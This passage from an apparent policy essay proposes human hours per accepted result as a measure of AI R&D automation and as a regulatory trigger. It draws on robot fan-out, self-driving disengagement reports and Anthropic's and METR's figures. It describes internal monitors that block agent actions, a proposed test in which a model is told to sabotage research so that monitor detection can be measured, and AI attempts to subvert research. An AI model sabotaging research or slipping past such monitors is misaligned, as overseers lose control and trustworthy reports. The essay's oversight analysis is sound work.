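A year later, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* simplified the formula to activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A driver steers almost the whole time a car is moving, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot that runs for 60 days after one day of set-up has a fan-out of 60.

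Like hours per result, fan-out depends on the difficulty of the task. A robot among more obstacles stops sooner, so Olsen and Wood insist on comparing robots at the same task complexity. Fan-out also depends on trust. They first measured neglect time by putting a robot in a random place with a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. This gave much longer times than they saw in real use, because users noticed trouble ahead and redirected the robots early, or gave them short, safe goals. Steering time can likewise fall because researchers trust an agent more, even if the agent is no better.

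A long neglect time isn't always an advantage. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, an agent that takes all night to do a job that another finishes in an hour is no more autonomous. They also count re-engineering and reprogramming a robot as interaction, and this work can take far more time than the robot spends running by itself. In research, it corresponds to set-up time.

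Adding robots raises the interaction time for each one, because the user has to decide which robot needs help and remember what it was doing. A researcher with ten agents has the same problem, so her steering time per result could rise as she adds agents, even if each agent works as well as before.

Fan-out leaves out the time people spend checking finished work. In Olsen and Wood's simulated world, a robot has either touched its target or not, so checking doesn't take hours. Suppose a research agent works for three hours after 15 minutes of steering. Its fan-out is 3.25/0.25, or 13. If each output also needs a two-hour check, and the agent waits for it, the person spends 2.25 hours per cycle and can keep only 5.25/2.25, or about 2.3, agents busy. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays per eight hours of human labour resembles the fan-out of 13, because it also leaves out verification.

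### Miles per disengagement

California tried to track the autonomy of self-driving cars by counting human interventions. Its earlier rules, since replaced, required companies testing these cars to report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how many disengagements occurred. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode after the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over.

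Miles per disengagement rose quickly. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles in 2018, about twice the 5,600 miles in its previous report, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). According to The Robot Report, its competitor Cruise claimed an average of 28,520 miles per disengagement for 2020 and more than 60,000 for the second half of that year. The companies questioned the value of these numbers, but Claims Journal (2020) describes them as the only standardized measure of the technology that the American public could see.

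The count was flawed partly because it depended on how cautious the people in the cars were. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 and found that human drivers had started an average of 86% of disengagements, some of them as a precaution. A company could therefore have improved its figure by telling drivers to intervene later. The reports rarely helped readers tell precautions from failures, because testers gave distinct descriptions in only 4% of them.

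An intervention also did not show what the car would have done without it. In IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, raised a related question about Waymo's improvement. He asked whether the system could have pulled over safely in the cases where it handed over control. Similarly, time spent steering a research agent doesn't show whether the agent would have corrected its mistakes without the user's help. A group can test this by leaving the agent alone after the first briefing in a few randomly chosen attempts, then comparing how often these and the steered attempts pass the usual check.

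Companies also used their testing permits for different purposes. Only Waymo and Cruise ran large, general-purpose programmes, so comparing their disengagement rates with other companies' meant little. Comparing a company with its own past was more useful when the change was large. IEEE Spectrum reports that Cruise's rate fell from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles to under 3 between June 2015 and September 2016. Different roads or drivers could explain some of that fall, but a change of more than a hundredfold probably includes real progress.

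The most serious omission was human help from outside the car. In November 2023, Gizmodo reported that remote assistants had been helping Cruise's cars as often as every four to five miles. Cruise's chief executive had largely confirmed an earlier newspaper account of this support. For 2020, Cruise had claimed 28,520 miles per disengagement. The two figures come from different years and count different events, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone who used miles per disengagement to measure human labour would have missed most of it. Companies with a permit to deploy their cars, not just test them, never had to report disengagements for the deployed cars.

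Even counting Cruise's remote staff would not have shown whether they could prevent an accident. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Fortune (2024) reports that hourly workers watched Cruise's fleet around the clock, but by the time they received a three-second video, the car had misclassified the collision and begun to move. Hours of supervision are useful only if the supervisor can see the problem in time to act. In research, a person who glances at the logs of twenty agents may spend time on supervision without being able to correct much.

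In February 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) published disengagement reports covering more than 9 million test miles. Two months later, it stopped requiring them. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports had not given "meaningful safety insights" and that they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report total miles, hard braking, system failures that made a test driver take over, and driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane. All of these rules except the one on braking also cover deployed cars.

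The new reports separate interventions by cause, which makes them more informative but also more dependent on the companies' judgement, since each company must decide whether a driver took over in response to a failure or as a precaution. Stakeholders who wanted to avoid reporting routine deactivations had asked for the change. A research group can get the benefit without the same risk by continuing to record total steering time and noting in each entry whether the person was correcting an error, answering the agent's question or only checking as a precaution.

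### Other reasons the figure can fall

In research, similar problems can make hours per result fall even when the AI has not become more autonomous. Each problem would show up in a second figure reported alongside hours per result.

| Reason for the fall | Companion figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | Average unaided baseline per accepted result | The baseline falls as well |
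| Unreported failures | Attempts per accepted result, counted from agent logs | The logs contain attempts that the time sheets don't |
| Hours moved to outsiders | The outsiders' subtotal | It rises as the group's own hours fall |
| AI reviewers in place of people | Share of results a person reviewed, and escaped defects for each kind of review | The share falls and results reviewed only by AI contain more defects |
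| Less care | Escaped defects found by blind audits | The defect rate rises |

Suppose the invented series had fallen from 30 to 10 hours per result because the group switched from problems that take 50 hours by hand to ones that take 15. The human-time ratio would have risen from 30/50, or 0.6, to 10/15, or 0.67, so people would be saving a smaller share of their time. A group that doubts its baselines can test each new model on new problems of the same kind. This is a fairer test than reusing old problems, because the model may have seen the published solutions and the staff will remember the difficulties.

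Failed attempts are easy to leave out of the count because nobody has to write them up. If the group in the third period had also spent six hours on each of 20 abandoned attempts and left those hours out, the correct figure would be 13 hours per result instead of 10. Agent logs and computing bills record attempts automatically, so comparing them with the time sheets shows which attempts are missing.

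If the group passed half of its 320 verification hours to referees or clients, its own hours per result would drop from 10 to 6, while the total would stay at 10. Outsiders seldom record their time, but the group can ask a sample of them how long they spent, or at least report how many outsiders checked each result. As with Cruise's remote staff, a rough estimate of this time is better than leaving it out.

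Replacing human reviewers with AI is harder to judge, because the AI may catch as many errors as people did and so relieve them of unnecessary work. Chan and colleagues propose a record that could distinguish this gain from a loss of quality. For a random sample of outputs, a company would record whether and how a person reviewed each one, how much AI assisted the review, and any defects, including how serious they were and whether they appeared during review, before use or after. It would then compare defect rates across levels of review.

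Comparing defects in human-reviewed outputs with defects in other outputs can be misleading, because a sensible group sends its riskiest outputs to people. Human-reviewed outputs may then contain more defects even if people are the better reviewers. The group can avoid this by choosing some outputs at random for human review, whatever their apparent risk. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors, which would make the AI's work look better than it is. Companies may also use "human review" to mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit, so this record is more useful for following one company than for ranking several.

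Carelessness shows up only when somebody rechecks accepted work. The auditors need to spend the same time on each result in every period, or they might become careless too and report fewer defects. Planting a few known errors in the audited work shows what share the auditors catch. If they found 8 of 10 planted errors last year and only 4 of 10 this year, an unchanged number of reported defects would suggest that real defects had doubled, provided the planted errors were about as hard to find as real ones.

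### A figure near zero

Suppose steering falls almost to zero while verification stays at eight hours per result. The agents could then do this class of work from a short briefing, but people would still decide which results to accept. The verification hours would not be evidence that people were still needed for accuracy, because a group that requires a full review of every result will record those eight hours even if the AI has stopped making mistakes.

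If verification time also falls close to zero, that would be strong evidence that AI can do this class of work almost alone to the stated standard, provided that baselines are stable, records of failures are complete and audits find few defects. Without that supporting data, the drop might only mean that people had stopped checking. A total of exactly zero hours would be a bad sign, because audits require human time.

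Even good evidence would apply only to the kind of result that the series tracks. A group might need a few minutes of human time per result for data extraction and several weeks for designing a new experiment. Averaging the two together would give a low figure, because agents can deliver hundreds of extractions for each experiment.

A figure near zero also would not show that AI was choosing the direction of the research. If a person spends ten hours deciding what a thousand agent projects should investigate, that decision adds only 36 seconds per result, even though a different decision could have changed all thousand results. Chan and colleagues suggest two other records that would help show who is making such decisions. One is a survey after each high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run, that asks whether AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendation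 largely unchanged. The other is a list of the actions AI systems may take without human approval. The survey relies on honest answers, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations.

Total human hours might not fall even if hours per result do. If hours per result fell from 10 to 0.1 while the number of accepted results grew from 40 to 4,000, the group would still spend 400 hours. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a company could keep all its researchers, or hire more, as long as some of the work still depended on them.

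## Using the figures as a threshold

A government could in principle require a laboratory to slow down once its human hours per result fell below a set level. This figure would show when agents had taken over most of the researchers' work, even if the laboratory kept all its researchers and looked much the same from outside. No laboratory, auditor or government appears to have adopted such a rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for AI R&D automation in their safety policies, but according to Chan and colleagues, these concern how much AI adds to research or speeds it up. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, is a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

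The companies have published some figures that come close to human hours, and it's worth seeing how close before designing a threshold.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates its research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

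| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | Everything from identifying the problem to deploying the solution, with nobody involved |

Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, of which 378 were the most specific categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

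By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Rating errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise that large. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. But a second Claude model is not an independent judge, because it could misread the same records in the same way. Using a new judge in a later edition could also change the percentage even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could test the ratings by having people rate forty or fifty of the categories without seeing Claude's answers.

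Analyses at the same level can also require very different amounts of human time. Suppose two analyses would each take 40 hours by hand. In one, a person writes a page of instructions and spends an hour with the agent. In the other, she supervises for 15 hours. Both could be rated AL4, though their human-time ratios are 0.025 and 0.375. If better agents cut the 15 hours to one, the rating would stay at AL4. A much smaller saving on another task could move that task from AL3 to AL4 and raise the index.

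The index also depends on how the categories are weighted. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 equally weighted categories. If each of those takes 2 hours by hand and each of the others takes 20, Claude leads only 3% of the hours. If the lengths are reversed, it leads 78%.

### Fifty cases a week

Anthropic published oversight data with the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checked the work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases each week went to people for review.

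Thirty thousand agents running all week add up to about five million agent-hours, so the 50 cases people received that week come to roughly one per 100,000 agent-hours. If each case took an hour, this would be 50 hours of human work a week. That figure covers only safety monitoring, so it doesn't measure how much people check the agents' work overall. It excludes the time an engineer spends checking an agent's experiment, and an agent that drops a group of records without bad intent may never set off an alarm.

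The 50 cases also don't show how much dangerous behaviour the monitors missed. To measure this, Chan and colleagues suggest that a company instruct a model to sabotage research in a test copy of its systems, then report how often its monitors caught the attempt. An auditor would need that detection rate as well as the number of escalations.

### Agent hours and interventions

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic has also published data in hours. In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more total hours than its employees for the first time. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the people directing them.

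The same data show how much these agents still depend on people. They spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, though some of that waiting may only mean that people left sessions open when they went home. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, the agents ran for only about 1.2 hours per human hour. The share of interactive sessions that went to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures don't include accepted results or unaided baselines, so they can't be turned into a human-time ratio.

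OpenAI reports interventions instead. In September, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, people had still intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, Help Net Security reported. Its November figures give the share of tasks that agents completed on their own, which was 35% in October for tasks of that length.

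An intervention rate counts a one-line answer the same as an afternoon of repairs. Suppose agents attempt ten six-hour tasks, finish four alone, and get a person's help once on each of the other six. The intervention rate is 60% whether each intervention takes five minutes or three hours, but the total steering time for those 60 hours of work is half an hour in the first case and 18 hours in the second. Neither total includes the time people spent checking the results.

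### Anthropic's threshold is a pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take extra precautions, defines its threshold by the speed of progress. In the version Chan and colleagues quote, AI has to compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The past few months have shown how hard it can be to tell when a company has reached such a threshold.

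In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same risk report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but says those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

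METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The estimate depends on which models are included. It was about 1.7 before METR added the latest unreleased ones, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

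Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, was dated one day earlier and stated, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

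Any threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertain estimates. The central estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, would have met a threshold of two if the interval only had to include two, but not if the central estimate or the whole interval had to be above two. A threshold in human hours would need the same kind of rule, because its baselines are also estimates.

The larger problem with an hours-based threshold is that people still controlled the research METR studied. They mostly used AI as an assistant, and nothing Anthropic measured was fully autonomous in August. A government waiting for human hours to approach zero would have seen no reason to act while progress was roughly doubling. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had similarly criticised Anthropic's February risk report for an argument that missed the possibility of substantial acceleration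 before research is fully automated.

### What ratio corresponds to a doubling?

A rough calculation shows how far human hours would have to fall for progress to double. Under Redwood Research's assumptions, faster staff leave about a third of progress unaffected. If they do everything L times as fast and computing power stays the same, then

overall pace = 1/3 + (2/3)·L^0.55

Setting the pace to 2 gives L^0.55 = 2.5, so L is about 5.3. If AI makes people 5.3 times as fast at the same work, they need 1/5.3 of the hours, which is a human-time ratio of 0.19. Redwood's range of labour exponents gives very different ratios.

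| Labour exponent | How much faster staff must work | Human-time ratio at which progress doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 times | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 0.27 |

With the middle exponent, people would still spend about 11 minutes on work that used to take an hour. The ratio has to cover all research work, including meetings and choosing what to study, and staff have to put the hours they save into more research. If AI reduces the ratio to 0.19 for coding alone, the overall pace rises by much less.

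Anthropic's numbers are not very consistent under this formula. Staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, which would imply a ratio of about 0.08 and a pace of 2.9 times the old one. METR measured a pace of 1.9 times the old one, which corresponds to staff working 4.7 times as fast. The self-reports came from informal Slack polls and interviews, so they are probably too high, but they may also describe only the work people use AI for. The formula may also be wrong. A regulator choosing a threshold today would have little basis for preferring 0.2 to 0.1.

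### Writing the rule

A laboratory and its auditor would have to agree on a complete rule, not just a number. The values in this table are invented to show what such a rule might contain.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Class of work | Experiments on training methods that would take 20 to 80 hours by hand |
| Trigger | Human-time ratio below 0.2, or steering ratio below 0.1, for two quarters running |
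| Hours counted | All human hours, including failed attempts and outside reviewers |
| Minimum audit | 59 randomly chosen results per quarter, each fully rechecked |
| Missing review | Charged at the standard number of hours |
| Access | The auditor reads the original logs and chooses which results to recheck |
| Response | An inspection within 30 days, and no larger training run until it is finished |

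The class of work has to be narrow, because thousands of quick jobs could otherwise lower the overall average. It should also separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, since few people would want to slow down a laboratory because AI had automated its safety tests. The balance between the two differs with the kind of work. At Anthropic, in one week of July, safety took about 6% of the computing power for all AI R&D and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D.

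The two triggers correspond to different dangers. The total ratio is relevant to the pace of research, because all human hours limit how much the same staff can do. The steering ratio, which divides steering hours alone by the unaided baseline, shows how much people still direct the work. The two ratios move quite differently in the invented series whose hours per result fell from 30 to 10, against a baseline of 50.

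| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-time ratio | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Steering ratio | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

If each period is a quarter, the steering ratio first falls below 0.1 in the third quarter, and one more quarter below 0.1 would set off the trigger. The total ratio has only just reached its limit, because checking still takes eight hours per result.

The audit shows whether the ratio is low because the agents are better or because the checking is worse. If 59 audits find no defects, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the rate of escaped defects is below 5%. At eight hours each, those audits take 472 hours, about one person's full-time work for a quarter. If the audits find many defects, the ratio is low because people accepted work they should have rejected. The laboratory may still have to slow down in that case, but the reason would be to clear a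 backlog of bad results.

Skipped review needs its own rule. Cutting verification in the third period from 320 hours to 80 lowers the ratio from 0.2 to 0.08, which would count towards the trigger. But if unreviewed results were left out of the calculation, a laboratory could avoid the trigger by checking less. For example, if the group fully reviews only 20 of its 40 results and leaves out the rest, it has spent 240 hours on results with a combined baseline of 1,000, and the ratio rises to 0.24.

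Adding the missing hours to the group's count solves both problems. The standard here is eight hours per result, so the auditor adds 240 hours for the group that spent only 80 on verification, and its ratio stays at 0.2. The auditor reports the missing review separately, as a breach. The standard can be lowered once audits show that a shorter check is enough, and the time saved counts towards the trigger only after that.

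### Which way a laboratory would cheat

A company has reason to understate its human hours if it wants to impress investors, and to overstate them if it faces a forced slowdown. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Padding the hours would be easy. The invented group has 80 steering hours in the third period and would need 200 to keep its steering ratio at 0.1. One person could add the missing 120 in three weeks by sending agents instructions they don't need.

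Comparing time sheets with agent logs would expose invented hours but not useless ones. To detect useless hours, the auditor can randomly choose some attempts in which agents work alone after the first briefing, then compare the results with those of supervised attempts. A laboratory could still write longer briefings for attempts it knows will be unsupervised, so the auditor should choose those attempts after the briefing is finished.

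A legal minimum of human involvement would force laboratories to pad their hours. If the law required ten human hours per result, no laboratory could report fewer, and a trigger set at five would never take effect. Governments could avoid this conflict by requiring particular checks, such as the random audits, and letting the remaining hours fall. Chan and colleagues list minimum human involvement among the decisions policymakers may face, but they don't recommend it and leave whether and how to require it to future research.

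They do recommend that governments adopt a system of confidential reporting, with the results possibly published only as totals for the whole industry. The four measures they consider most promising for it are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the division of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. They don't include researchers' time among the four, but recommend that companies track it themselves and that outside organisations build the software. California already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a description is much weaker than a measured ratio.

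### Who would see the logs

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful test of what outside access can achieve. METR saw a private risk report, benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of their progress, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that had mattered most for METR's conclusions about risk. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, so readers can't judge whether they would have agreed with METR's interpretation.

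Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is hard to dismiss, since a safety audit would defeat its purpose if it helped every laboratory accelerate.

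A quarterly total of human hours for a broad class of work reveals little about the methods used. Chan and colleagues rate time data as low to moderate in sensitivity, and data on how computing power is divided as high. An auditor could read the logs in private and publish the ratio, the number of results and the defect rate.

Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who could do this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own employees. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that they are to monitor key metrics, verify safety practices and report incidents. So far the plans don't include a ratio of human hours.

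### Whether hours would make a good trigger

The best argument for using human hours is that they measure how much people still direct and check the work that improves models, and a slowdown is partly meant to protect that involvement. A benchmark can show that models are improving twice as fast, but not whether people are still involved. Hours are also easier to verify than counterfactual claims. An auditor can watch a researcher for an afternoon and compare what she did with her time sheet, but can't observe how much progress Anthropic would have made in a year without AI. The human-time ratio does need an unaided baseline, which is also a counterfactual, but a laboratory can test it by having people do some of the tasks without AI.

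However, hours are only known late. Chan and colleagues say that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, by which time the chance to intervene may have narrowed. This problem would be severe for quarterly hours, because a quarter's figure stays provisional until its projects finish. If METR is right that the models of mid-July may have crossed a threshold that Anthropic declared met in November, the pace criterion was slow too, but Anthropic could at least take future models into account when applying it.

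An hours-based rule could do something similar by extrapolating. In the invented series, steering falls from 0.4 to 0.12 between the first two periods. If it fell by the same proportion again, it would reach 0.036, so the laboratory would know a quarter ahead that steering was likely to fall below 0.1. This forecast would be unreliable because it uses only two points and a new model could change the trend.

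The most important change could be the smallest in the data. Suppose people spend 50 hours on research that would have taken 1,000 by hand, and 10 of the 50 go into deciding which experiments to run. If AI learns to make those decisions, the ratio of hours spent to hours by hand falls from 0.05 to 0.04, which readers could easily mistake for noise. But if choosing experiments was the last step that had to wait for people, progress might speed up dramatically. Chan and colleagues describe this risk for their metrics in general.

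False alarms are possible too. Agents might take over a whole class of experiments without changing the pace of research, because the laboratory lacks the computing power to run more of them. Human hours for that class would fall close to zero, and a strict rule would slow the laboratory down even though its research had not sped up. That would be a mistake if the rule is mainly meant to prevent overly fast progress, but it might not be if the rule is meant to ensure that people still understand the research.

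Any threshold could produce both kinds of error, so a low ratio is better evidence for opening an inspection than for ordering a slowdown. An unnecessary halt to training could harm a laboratory far more than an unnecessary inspection, which wastes some weeks of an auditor's time. Inspectors could examine the pace of progress, the defect rate and the decisions AI makes before anyone stops a training run. Toner and colleagues caution that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, which is a reason to keep the bar for an inspection low.

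Some ways of slowing AI development need no trigger. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait does not depend on proof that research has become autonomous. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, without citing an incident or measurement as the cause.

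A fixed wait is hard to game by rearranging time sheets, but someone still has to choose its length. In the same post, Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, several times what Anthropic has adopted, and said the company may lengthen its own wait over time. The hours people spend checking a model's work could help set the length. If researchers need eight weeks to check what a new model contributed during its tests, a two-week wait lets the model start work on its successor with most of that checking unfinished.
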